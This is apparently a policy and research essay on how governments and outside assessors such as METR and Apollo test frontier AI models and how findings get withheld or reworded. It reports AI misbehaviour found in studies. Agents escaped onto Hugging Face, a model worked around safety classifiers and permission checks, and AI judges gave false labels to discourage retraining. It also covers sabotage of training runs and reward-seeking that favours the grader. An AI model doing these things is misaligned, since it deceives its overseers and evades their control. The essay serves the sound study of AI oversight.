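The text of the Act gives each side some support. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and OpenAI's agents reached the real world. But the Act defines such testing as something a developer does to gather data, and OpenAI hadn't planned to test its agents on Hugging Face. The Commission's position makes practical sense, because the exemption would otherwise protect a developer whose failed experiment damaged other companies. Scannell may still have the better reading of the law, whose drafters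 didn't foresee this problem.

Another argument is that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, according to people familiar with the inquiries cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). This could bring more of a developer's internal work under the Act, but it is also harder to reconcile with the exemption. If the Commission can act only after a model escapes and affects Europe, it may be unable to act on an experiment that nearly goes wrong inside a California laboratory.

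Virkkunen said in October that the existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The inquiries will test that claim. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. The Commission has not concluded that either company broke the law.

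### The US bill that one senator stopped

On 29 September 2026, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have made government access to new frontier models compulsory. He requested unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, so there was no vote to show how much support the bill had.

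The bill was called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, as Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, reported. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its main requirements:

- An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls.
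- Frontier developers would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release.
- They would also need safety plans.
- They would have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

Forty-five days is more than twice the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to GPT-5 before its release. But a deadline for sharing the model wouldn't by itself solve the problem AISI had with GPT-5.5. A developer could hand over a model 45 days early and change its safeguards three days before launch. The board would have needed a standard requiring developers to submit the final safeguards too, early enough for them to be tested.

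Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii and co-sponsor of the bill, argued that companies approaching record stock market listings couldn't be expected to voluntarily put safety ahead of shareholder profit. President Donald Trump said the company leaders at the White House that day could regulate themselves "because they're outstanding people". Trump and the executives signed a voluntary commitment that left each company responsible for the safety of its own technology.

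Cruz objected that the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and preferred a role for "independent judges". Cruz also wanted federal law to deal with the growing number of different state AI laws, described AI as a race with China, and warned against legislating hastily or without both parties.

The worry about the Commerce Department is the most persuasive of these. A board that can order changes to a model needs protection from political pressure, and it may not have that inside a department whose head the president can fire at will. The argument about China is less convincing as an objection to this bill. A 45-day wait before public release would cost a developer some sales, but it wouldn't stop the developer from using the model internally or training its successor.

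Earlier in September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bipartisan talks had stalled by the day of Cruz's objection, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said work was continuing on a separate bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, publicly backed mandatory testing before release, so opposition to it didn't simply follow party lines.

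On 1 October Warner promised to keep pushing the bill but expected Congress to be away until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Schatz wanted the Senate to address the issue between the elections and the start of the new Congress, or sooner if there was a catastrophe.

US authorities can compel some evidence without a new AI law. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, confirmed an investigation of several AI developers in September, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for documents about safety incidents, Bot Mutiny reports, citing Axios. Such documents can help show whether a company misled or harmed consumers, but they can't replace testing a dangerous model before release.

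### A government's own conflicts of interest

A government body doesn't lose sales when it reports that a model is unsafe. But it answers to politicians who also want economic growth, military strength and good relations with the companies it assesses.

Fears about competitiveness have slowed the implementation of the EU's AI Act, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The EU has delayed important rules for high-risk AI systems. Commissioners were also undecided whether to regulate more strictly, because doing so could hurt the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries didn't follow. These are legitimate concerns for a government, but they give it a reason to want a reassuring answer from its assessor.

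In the United States, competition with China creates similar pressure. Roll Call reports that Cruz and the Trump administration have put it ahead of regulation for the past two years. If CAISI found that the most advanced American model should be delayed, it would give its own government a reason to slow down in a race the government wants to win.

A government assessor can find it hard to appear neutral because the government also uses these models for defence and intelligence. In April 2026 Anthropic was challenging in court the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. At the same time, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and Trump said that a deal with the Defense Department was possible. A harsh CAISI report on Mythos that month could have looked like retaliation, and a favourable one could have looked like preparation for the deal.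 There is no evidence that the dispute changed any of CAISI's findings.

Voluntary access gives governments another reason to stay on good terms with developers. In April, Anthropic limited Mythos to American organisations and AISI. According to Transformer, central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries worried that they were at a disadvantage. Even CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, reportedly lacked access. Pisonero Hernández notes in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Anthropic later offered the model to the EU's cybersecurity agency. A government that fears being denied access may be reluctant to publish a finding that embarrasses the company.

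#### Control over leaders and remits

Politicians can also influence an assessment by choosing who leads the assessor. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, was reportedly about to become CAISI's director in April 2026. The Commerce Department decided against him during his onboarding and reportedly chose Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, instead.

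The department may have had good reasons, since Burns had a conflict of interest from working for two companies that CAISI might assess. But the episode shows how easily the department can replace CAISI's leadership. A future director who wants to publish an unwelcome finding would have to consider that.

Governments can also change what their assessors work on. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on standards, innovation and national security. Both bodies kept testing for serious risks such as cyberattacks, but a narrower remit can still prevent unwelcome findings in the areas it excludes.

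A fixed term for the director, with dismissal only for misconduct, would offer some protection. So would a right to publish without a minister's approval, except where this would reveal dangerous details. The EU's Scientific Panel is closer to this model because its members serve fixed terms in a personal capacity. But the panel only advises, and the AI Office is still part of the Commission.

### Legal powers with a small staff

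Virkkunen told the European Parliament in 2026 that the AI Office has more than 140 employees, just over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. METR may have about as many staff as that unit, but it can choose a few narrow questions to study, while the AI Office has to supervise every large developer that offers general-purpose models in Europe.

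Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, complained that the Commission works too slowly for AI and that its enforcement falls short. The Hugging Face case supports the complaint about speed. OpenAI disclosed the breach in July, but the Commission was still deciding in December whether to open a formal investigation. A company can train and deploy a new model in that time, so an investigation may establish what went wrong with a model the company no longer uses.

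METR and Redwood Research had no legal power to demand evidence when they investigated the breach, and OpenAI didn't let them send requests to the model involved. The AI Office could try to compel that access, unless the research exemption prevents it.

Compulsory powers and outside expertise would therefore be more useful together. The AI Act already lets the AI Office appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. A team with METR's skills could do the technical work, while the AI Office secured access and the Commission decided whether to restrict the model. The experts would have to disclose their ties to developers, and the Commission would need to pay them enough that they didn't rely on those developers for their next job.

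This arrangement would still be slow if every request began with months of correspondence. Legal deadlines for access, such as the 45 days in Warner's bill, would help more than larger fines. With deadlines, the government would also learn of a developer's refusal before a release, when it could still respond.

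## How findings are withheld or reworded before publication

Even an assessor with good access can't warn the public unless its findings are published with their meaning unchanged. A developer can prevent this before the assessor starts work.

### Missing tests and narrow ones

A developer can avoid having to withhold a finding by not commissioning the test that would produce it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, didn't request an external review of the August 2026 risk report, though this appears harmless because outsiders reviewed parts of the report. No frontier developer is publicly known to have skipped a test because it feared the result. Such a case would be hard to prove, because the only evidence might be a conversation between two managers.

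Internal auditors, who check whether a company follows its own procedures, might notice that a test is missing. Few AI companies seem to give them this job. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies and gives seven of them 0% for involving internal audit.

A developer can also order a test but narrow its scope. In the clearest public dispute of this kind, Apollo complained that OpenAI limited its pilot to part of one model's training, which OpenAI calls a mischaracterisation. A written argument can also be too narrow, even if nobody restricted the testing. In a February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic limited its overall conclusion to models working inside the company. METR objected in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that harmful behaviour might spread among copies of the model outside the company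 and then reach the copies inside. METR rated this a minor issue and dropped the objection after Anthropic revised the report.

Readers can spot a narrow test more easily if they know its conditions. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that assessments increasingly need to disclose which system the assessor tested, which tools the model had, how the assessor drew out the model's abilities and what resources were available. Readers would then know if an assessor had tested a model for only two days and without internet access. They still wouldn't know what else the assessor had asked to do, so Transluce's plan to publish the requests that OpenAI declines is useful.

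### Publishing the best of three results

Suppose a model is dangerous and each of three independent assessors has a 70% chance of detecting the problem. If the developer hires one of them and publishes whatever it finds, the public gets a false clean report 30% of the time.

A developer that hires three assessors and publishes only the most favourable report needs just one of them to miss a problem. If each assessor independently has a 70% chance of detecting it, all three will do so 34.3% of the time (0.7³), so the developer will have a false clean report to publish the other 65.7% of the time. With five assessors the figure is 83%, and with ten it is 97%, even if every assessor is honest and careful.

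How much a clean report should reassure readers depends on how it was selected. Suppose readers initially see a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. A safe model always gets a clean result, and each assessor independently has a 30% chance of clearing a dangerous one. A clean report from a single assessor should lower the readers' estimate to 7%, but only to 14% if the developer picked the best of three reports. Three clean reports from three assessors would lower it below 1%. A developer that selects in secret therefore leads readers to estimate the risk at 7% when they should estimate it at 14%, and withholds the most informative results.

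Real assessors' errors are unlikely to be independent. They may use the same benchmarks or receive the same unrepresentative checkpoint, and a model that recognises tests could mislead all of them at once. If all three always reach the same result, the developer gains nothing by choosing between them, and the chance of a false clean report falls back to 30%. But readers then learn no more from all three reports than from one. If the assessors share the same result half the time and are independent otherwise, the developer has a false clean report to publish 48% of the time. All three assessors miss the problem 16% of the time, compared with 2.7% if they were fully independent. Three honest clean reports are therefore less reassuring when errors are correlated, even though the developer gains less by choosing between reports.

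Registering assessments in advance would let readers see when results had gone unpublished. Before testing starts, the developer and assessor would publish an entry with the model, the question, the assessor's name and a date for the report. If three entries led to only one report, and it was favorable, readers would know to ask about the other two. For the same reason, many medical journals refuse to publish clinical trials that researchers didn't register beforehand. A developer could still get around a register by letting an assessor try the model informally first, or by registering a question so vague that almost any report would answer it. The rules would have to cover informal access and require a reasonably specific question.

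Anthropic's agreements with METR for its 2026 reviews let Anthropic veto publication, but METR could say publicly at any time that it was reviewing the report. If Anthropic had used the veto, people could have asked why the review never appeared.

OpenAI's contracts gave it more room to select which findings were published. In excerpts the company released in November 2025, one clause required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. The clause doesn't limit the grounds on which OpenAI could refuse, so it amounts to a veto. Another clause ended most confidentiality obligations after two years, though not those covering trade secrets, but by then a model would probably be obsolete. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and METR and Apollo have both published reports after such a review.

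Developers also choose which outside findings to include in their system cards. OpenAI says in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it reports them "where possible and relevant", which leaves the company to decide what is relevant. No frontier developer is publicly known to have commissioned several outside assessments of the same danger and published only the most favorable one, but without a register of assessments, outsiders might never hear of the unpublished ones.

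### OpenAI's economic research

The best-known allegation of selective publication concerns jobs and the economy. In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four sources, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the negative effects of AI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that at least two employees had quit over this. One was Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September and now works at METR. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that he wrote in a farewell message that the team faced a tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

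OpenAI responded that it had only expanded the team's scope, as CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025) notes. This doesn't answer the allegation, because a team can study more topics and still find it harder to publish unfavourable results.

Gizmodo's article doesn't identify any study that OpenAI blocked, and most of its sources are anonymous. But Cunningham's message, the departures and an earlier complaint by Miles Brundage make the account more credible. Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and later the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, left in 2024 after finding that the publishing constraints had "become too much". In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he said that wanting more freedom to publish was one reason he left, but he also described OpenAI as an exciting place for many kinds of work.

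The team's place in the company gave it a further conflict of interest. Its head, chief economist Aaron Chatterji, reported to chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane, who is known for damage control. The team had recently published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That may be correct, but readers can't tell whether the team withheld less flattering results. OpenAI could make such findings more credible by moving the team out of public affairs and announcing each study before its results are known.

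### METR's three reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments are the best public record of how a developer and an outside assessor change each other's texts before publication. The October 2025 and March 2026 reviews covered sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The May 2026 review covered the risk that a model could automate research.

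| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models |
| Private material | Full report, internal review, samples of test data, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Full report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal review, staff survey questions, some results from monitoring the pace of research |
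| Redactions in Anthropic's report | Small and all marked | Five, all marked | None marked, but the argument relied on unpublished evidence |
| METR's view of the risk | Very low | Very low but not negligible | Very low, but Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this |
| Main objection | The model might hide simple misaligned reasoning | The model might recognise tests, and little evidence limited what it could do | The staff survey was too weak |
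| Effect of Anthropic's revisions | 23 issues fell to 12 | METR removed two significant and six minor issues | METR removed one significant and one minor issue |
| Versions of the review published | Final one | Both | Both |

#### A corrected answer and some useful redactions

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. One was that training hadn't directly rewarded or punished the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its plans. Anthropic first answered that the amount of pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated and found that it might not have been, so it revised parts of its report.

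If METR hadn't asked its question, the report would probably have relied on a wrong assumption, even though nobody was trying to hide the facts. METR couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to the list. It wanted to check them by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had done only one interview by the time it finished. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though one interview is a weak check.

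METR judged the redactions by their scope, the reasons for them, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. It asked Anthropic to summarise some removed information about differences in capability between models. In the final report, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute used for Opus 4, and added details about how Opus 4.1 differed. METR agreed that the figures should stay private, so readers learned what kind of evidence supported the argument without the numbers being revealed to competitors.

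In March, METR found that four of Anthropic's five redactions carried the label "intellectual property protection", although one of the four passages contained no intellectual property. That passage was commercially sensitive, as Anthropic had also said. METR would have added operational security to the label on the fifth redaction, which was made for public safety. It also thought Anthropic could have published some information from one redacted passage with little downside. These are small complaints, and METR said the redacted information had little influence on its conclusions.

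A report without redactions can still leave out a lot. Anthropic marked no passages for removal in the text that METR reviewed in May, but the text summarised internal tests and a survey whose details Anthropic hadn't published. METR didn't judge whether Anthropic should have left those details out. If a developer never puts sensitive evidence in its report, there is no redaction to show readers that it is missing.

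#### How a survey result lost its doubters

Anthropic's employee survey on Opus 4.6 is the best-documented example of wording that made a finding sound more reassuring than it was. The company asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify their answers and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

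In March, METR understood that all five had changed their answers, and objected that "0 of 16" somewhat overstated the result. By May, it had learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR wrote in its summary of that month's review that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

Even the other fifteen answers gave little reassurance, because the lowest option in the survey was a chance below 50%. Anthropic could have reported the same result if all fifteen respondents thought the chance was 40%. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a capability threshold.

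Anthropic said the five employees had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It had also disclosed their original answers in the model's system card. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic would have avoided much of the problem by asking all 16 employees the clarified question, since some of those who first said "unlikely" might have misunderstood it too.

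#### A test result without a score

A developer can also set aside a bad result by calling the test inconclusive. In February 2026 Anthropic described a test of whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave rarely enough for testers to miss it but often enough for it to appear in wider use. The company didn't give the score. It wrote that it had little confidence in the results because it hadn't managed to draw out the model's full ability.

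The explanation was reasonable, but it would have looked the same if the score had been alarming. METR asked, and Anthropic told it privately that the score was low. Anthropic then added information to the report that resolved METR's concern. No frontier developer is publicly known to have called a dangerous result inconclusive to hide it. Developers could remove most of the suspicion by always publishing the score next to the reasons for distrusting it.

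Another correction concerned Anthropic's report that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious side task. Anthropic later told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undiscovered problems.

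#### What readers can check with both versions

METR published two reviews in March, one of the report Anthropic had sent on 11 February and one of the revised report of 3 March. It did the same in May. In its summary of the March reviews, METR recommends the one based on the original report.

With both versions, a reader can see which objections METR dropped and look for the change in Anthropic's text that justified dropping each one. For example, Anthropic's February draft mainly considered reinforcement learning as a source of dangerous goals. METR objected that such goals could also come from earlier stages of training. METR's review of the March version omits this objection and raises the argument's rating from "significant issues" to "sufficient". If METR had dropped an objection without a matching change in the text, readers would have reason to suspect pressure.

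METR disclosed that the number of issues in its October 2025 review fell from 23 to 12, some of them new, but it didn't publish the earlier version. The drop probably reflects real improvements to Anthropic's report, but readers can't compare the two versions to confirm this.

Publishing both versions also keeps a record of what the developer first wrote. Otherwise a company could submit an overconfident draft, let the assessor correct it and get credit for a careful report. The record is still incomplete, because METR resolved some issues in private correspondence and exchanged earlier drafts of its reviews with Anthropic. Both revised reviews were also based partly on changes that Anthropic had yet to publish, though METR promised an update if the public text differed in ways that affected its opinion.

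Anthropic had a general veto over the March and May reviews and didn't use it. Its publication review led to one change, in March, when METR reworded its description of a minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. This is some evidence of restraint, especially in May, when METR wrote that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion each time, partly because Opus 4.6 had been in public use without a major incident, so it is unknown what Anthropic would have done if METR had concluded that the risk was high.

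### A delay for repairs or a veto

OpenAI published principles for outside assessments on 22 September 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with external safety experts, wrote them. The document sets out four areas for assessment and seven principles. Developers would get time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, and could request redactions.

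One of the four areas is the safety case, in which OpenAI has to make specific, testable claims and state its assumptions and the remaining risk. Assessors would check whether the evidence supports the claims, whether staff kept to the conditions and whether training rewarded deception. In another area, they would test whether safeguards withstand jailbreaks. Precise claims make it harder to soften a conclusion later, because readers can compare the final wording with the original claim. But OpenAI expects different assessors to examine different parts of a safety case, so readers would need all their reports to judge the whole argument.

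Delaying publication to allow time for repairs is reasonable if the details would help someone exploit the problem. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they disclose it. The METR researcher who found a way to evade Anthropic's monitoring by changing one setting had a similar reason to let the company fix the flaw first. There is much less reason to delay a conclusion such as "the evidence doesn't show that the risk is low", since nobody can use it in an attack.

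A veto lets the developer block publication of a finding. A delay differs from a veto if it ends on a known date, whether or not the developer has fixed the problem. Suppose an assessor tells the developer on 1 March that a model can switch off its monitoring, and the contract allows a 30-day delay. On 31 March the assessor publishes the original finding, the date it told the developer and the result of any new test.

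A publication delay can become a veto if it restarts whenever the developer submits a new version, or lasts until the developer considers the repair complete. The developer could also release the model two weeks before the delay ends, and customers would use it for those two weeks without knowing about the problem. The delay should end no later than the release, with the assessor withholding only the details an attacker would need. The assessor should publish the original finding even after a successful repair, because it shows what the developer's own tests missed.

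OpenAI's November pilots include disclosure periods too. There is no publicly known case of a frontier developer using a repair period to suppress a finding, but a slow review can make a report less useful even when everyone acts in good faith. METR began reviewing Anthropic's research argument on 6 March 2026 and sent the two versions of its report to the company for publication review on 27 April. Between those dates, Anthropic announced the more capable Mythos Preview, which the argument didn't cover.

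### How well the proposed remedies work

Editorial control lets assessors publish their own conclusions, which matters most when they disagree with the developer. The companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report had no editorial control, but they could still have withheld the evidence that made a conclusion convincing. An assessor might then publish "the risk is high" while the developer answers that no public evidence supports this. Editorial control also doesn't help if the developer never commissions a report.

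Requiring a developer to give reasons for redactions deters it from removing something merely because it is embarrassing. California law also requires developers to justify redactions in some of their own documents. Readers can't check a reason without seeing the hidden text, so the reasons work best if an assessor reads the full version, as METR did. Its complaint about one "intellectual property" label shows that an assessor can find mistakes this way without revealing secrets. The permitted reasons also need to be narrow. "Commercially sensitive" could cover almost any bad news about a publicly traded company, so a developer should have to explain how a competitor could use the information.

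The right to say that a redaction affects the conclusion is easy to grant an assessor and is probably the most useful of these remedies to ordinary readers. METR stated at the start of the Frontier Risk Report that, except where the text noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Charnock and colleagues want every embedded assessor to say whether redactions are material. The assessor should also be free to say in which direction the missing evidence points, and the developer must not be able to redact that statement. "The redacted evidence made us more worried" reveals no trade secret, but it gives readers much more information than "some redactions were material".

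The assessor's statement should also cover evidence the developer never included in its report. METR saw unpublished information about Opus 4.6 in private correspondence, but didn't assess whether Anthropic should have made each piece public. An assessor who checks only the marked redactions could truthfully call all of them reasonable even if the most important evidence is in another document.

An assessor can't explain every dispute in public, so someone outside management should receive an unredacted copy of the report. Charnock and colleagues name OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as bodies that could hear serious concerns. Their members could compare the full and public versions and ask executives to justify the differences. The assessor should send the copy directly, since an executive who wants to hide a finding could otherwise leave it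 out of both versions.

Members of a company oversight body may lack the time or technical knowledge to notice what a redaction changes. They would need their own expert staff and the power to order publication. A government office would be more independent of the developer, but it could also keep a finding secret for political reasons. Sending the same copy of the report to both would be safer, because the finding would stay secret only if both kept silent.

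## AI systems as assessors, and training that removes warning signs

A committee or government office that receives a full report still can't read all the evidence behind it. When Anthropic searched its records for cases where models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests, a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts. The company had Claude review them, and Claude found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

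But an AI system can only review what it receives. While assembling material for METR, Anthropic came across a set of transcripts that an earlier search by AI agents had missed, and these revealed the fourth incident.

### What AI assessors do

AI assessors run many of the tests and read the results. With Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, one model plays the users and colleagues in a simulated workplace while the model under test does its job. Another model can then read the transcript and classify what happened. Anthropic ran 2,300 automated sessions across about 1,150 scenarios for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 4a* of hugobowne's unofficial summary of the system card.

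Other AI assessors monitor agents as they work, including at OpenAI, where METR has tested the monitoring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This and similar behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

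AI assessors also check safety arguments. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of its alignment assessment and access to relevant staff discussions, and asked whether the draft misrepresented anything or left out important concerns. Mythos Preview called the draft a fair summary, and Anthropic published its answer. A developer can also ask a model to forecast risk, such as how often a fault found in testing will appear in a million real tasks. A forecast is harder to check than a label on a transcript, because the outcome may not be known for months.

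### What the developer controls

A developer has more power over an AI assessor it built than over any person it hires. It trains the assessor and may unintentionally teach it to be lenient. For instance, if staff give higher ratings to reviews that don't delay a launch, training on those ratings will produce more such reviews.

The developer also writes the assessor's instructions. An assessor told to report only clear violations will find fewer problems than one told to report anything suspicious. Some models will even say things they know are false if instructed to. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did this more often than other recent Claude models when it judged that the false claim would do little harm.

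The developer also chooses what evidence the AI assessor sees. Mythos Preview could compare the draft Opus 4.7 assessment only with the staff discussions that Anthropic let it see. Its approval is useful evidence that the draft matched those discussions, but weaker evidence that they covered everything important.

A developer can discard an AI assessor's report and ask for another, and it can get five in an afternoon. To get five chances at a favourable report from human assessors, it would have to hire five organisations and persuade four to keep quiet.

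Finally, the developer can replace the assessor with a more agreeable model. The change would look like a routine upgrade, and there would be no dismissed employee who might tell a journalist the reason for it. No developer is publicly known to have replaced an AI assessor because of its findings. An easy precaution would be to run the old and new assessors on the same transcripts and have an outsider examine the cases where only the old one flagged a problem.

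### Whether AI judges favour their own side

Researchers have mostly studied favouritism by asking models to score answers. The simplest measure compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with those it gives to others. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that this confuses bias with quality, since the judge's answers may be better, and uses trusted reference judgements to correct for it. Suppose a judge gives its own answer 8 out of 10 and a rival's 6. The simple measure would put the bias at two points, but if the reference score for the judge's answer is 7.5, the judge has overrated itself by only half a point.

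AI judges still show some bias after accounting for answer quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their own family. Llama 3 8B, a small model, scored its own answers more harshly.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the rank a panel of other models gave it. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the panel did, including Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so most of it seems to come from a preference for a certain kind of answer, regardless of which model the judge thinks wrote it.

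That result makes one of Anthropic's reassuring tests less informative. According to *Section 4b* of hugobowne's summary, Anthropic checked whether models rated transcripts higher when told that Claude had written them. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the difference was under 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. Because the test varied only the stated author, it couldn't detect a preference for the way Claude writes or behaves.

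*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested 10 frontier models on tasks such as judging whether code was correct or harmful. The models were most lenient towards actions they had just taken themselves, and showed much less leniency, or none, towards actions by people or other models. A developer that tests its monitor on other models' stored mistakes will therefore often overestimate how well the monitor catches its own.

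The bias isn't universal. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test that used judges from several developers, found no strong sign that judges favored models from their own family. But the judges didn't always agree with people. The weighted panel's agreement with human ratings was 0.55 on kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, says that using a model to judge the safety of a closely related model is a conflict of interest. The experiments support that concern, but they mostly measure preferences between answers and don't show how a judge would behave if an honest finding could delay its developer's next release. The closest evidence comes from hugobowne's summary, which says that the little self-serving bias left in Mythos Preview appeared as hesitancy to disparage Anthropic.

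### Judges that change a label because of its consequences

An AI assessor can also give a false result to protect something it values. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Some instructions would have helped with mass surveillance, and others with experiments meant to distress AI systems. The judges had to say whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

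The researchers then changed what they told the judge about how they would use the label. In the standard version, they said that labelling the model non-compliant would help train future models not to refuse. The table shows how often Mythos Preview gave the wrong label, out of 90 attempts in each version.

| Instructions to the judge | Wrong label |
|---|---|
| A truthful label will discourage refusals | 85.6% |
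| No stated consequence | 27.8% |
| A false label will discourage refusals | 16.7% |
| A truthful label will discourage refusals, with a stricter definition of compliance | 6.7% |
| A truthful label will discourage refusals, with an option to decline | 4.4% |

With the stricter definition, Mythos Preview gave no valid label 75.6% of the time, mostly because it refused. A missing label is much better than a false one, because the developer at least knows it is missing. But some judges still lied when they could have declined. Opus 4.8 returned the wrong label in 16.7% of attempts and Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7%.

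Judges from other developers made far fewer errors in the standard version, with error rates from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. This doesn't show that they are more honest in general, because Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about things Claude models tend to care about and didn't search as hard for subjects that might tempt the others.

The same problem appeared when the auditor that had run a whole simulation also wrote the label. In the standard version, Opus 4.6 mislabelled all ten of its runs and Sonnet 4.6 seven of ten. When the consequence was reversed, three models mislabelled none of their combined 30 runs.

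These judges were wrong because they disagreed with the developer, not because they were trying to please anyone, so even a developer with no interest in hiding anything would have received false data. Lynch and colleagues describe how two such failures could combine. A research agent might sabotage a training run it objects to, and the judge reading the transcript might not report it because it shares the objection.

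### How training can remove the sign and leave the problem

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores only the outputs a model produces during grading. A model that behaves well because it shares the developer's aims and one that has learned what the grader rewards can produce the same outputs and get the same reward, so more training with the same grader won't separate them.

Suppose a developer has 100 models, 20 of them faulty, and a test that catches 16 of the faulty ones and never fails a sound one. Of the 84 models that pass, 4 (4.8%) are faulty. The developer then retrains the 16 that failed, which repairs 8 and leaves the other 8 faulty but able to pass the test. All 100 models now pass, and 12 of them are faulty.

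The retraining cut the number of faulty models from 20 to 12, but it also made a pass less reassuring. A model that passes now has a 12% chance of being faulty, up from 4.8%. For a pass to be as reassuring as before, the retraining would have had to repair all 16, because even 15 repairs would leave 5 faulty models in 100. A developer that reports only "100% pass" gives readers no way to tell how many models were repaired.

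#### Models that side with the grader

To find out which kind of model a training run produces, researchers have to create a conflict between what the grader rewards and what everyone else wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by Apollo and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this by giving models false beliefs. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two.

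Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The measure of interest is the difference between them:

gap = broken promises when the grader rewards completion − broken promises when it rewards honesty

A model that follows its developer should have a negative gap. The gap was 16 percentage points (40% − 24%) for an earlier checkpoint from the training of OpenAI's o3 and 78 points (87% − 9%) for a late one. The late checkpoint was often explicit in its reasoning that it was choosing what the grader would reward.

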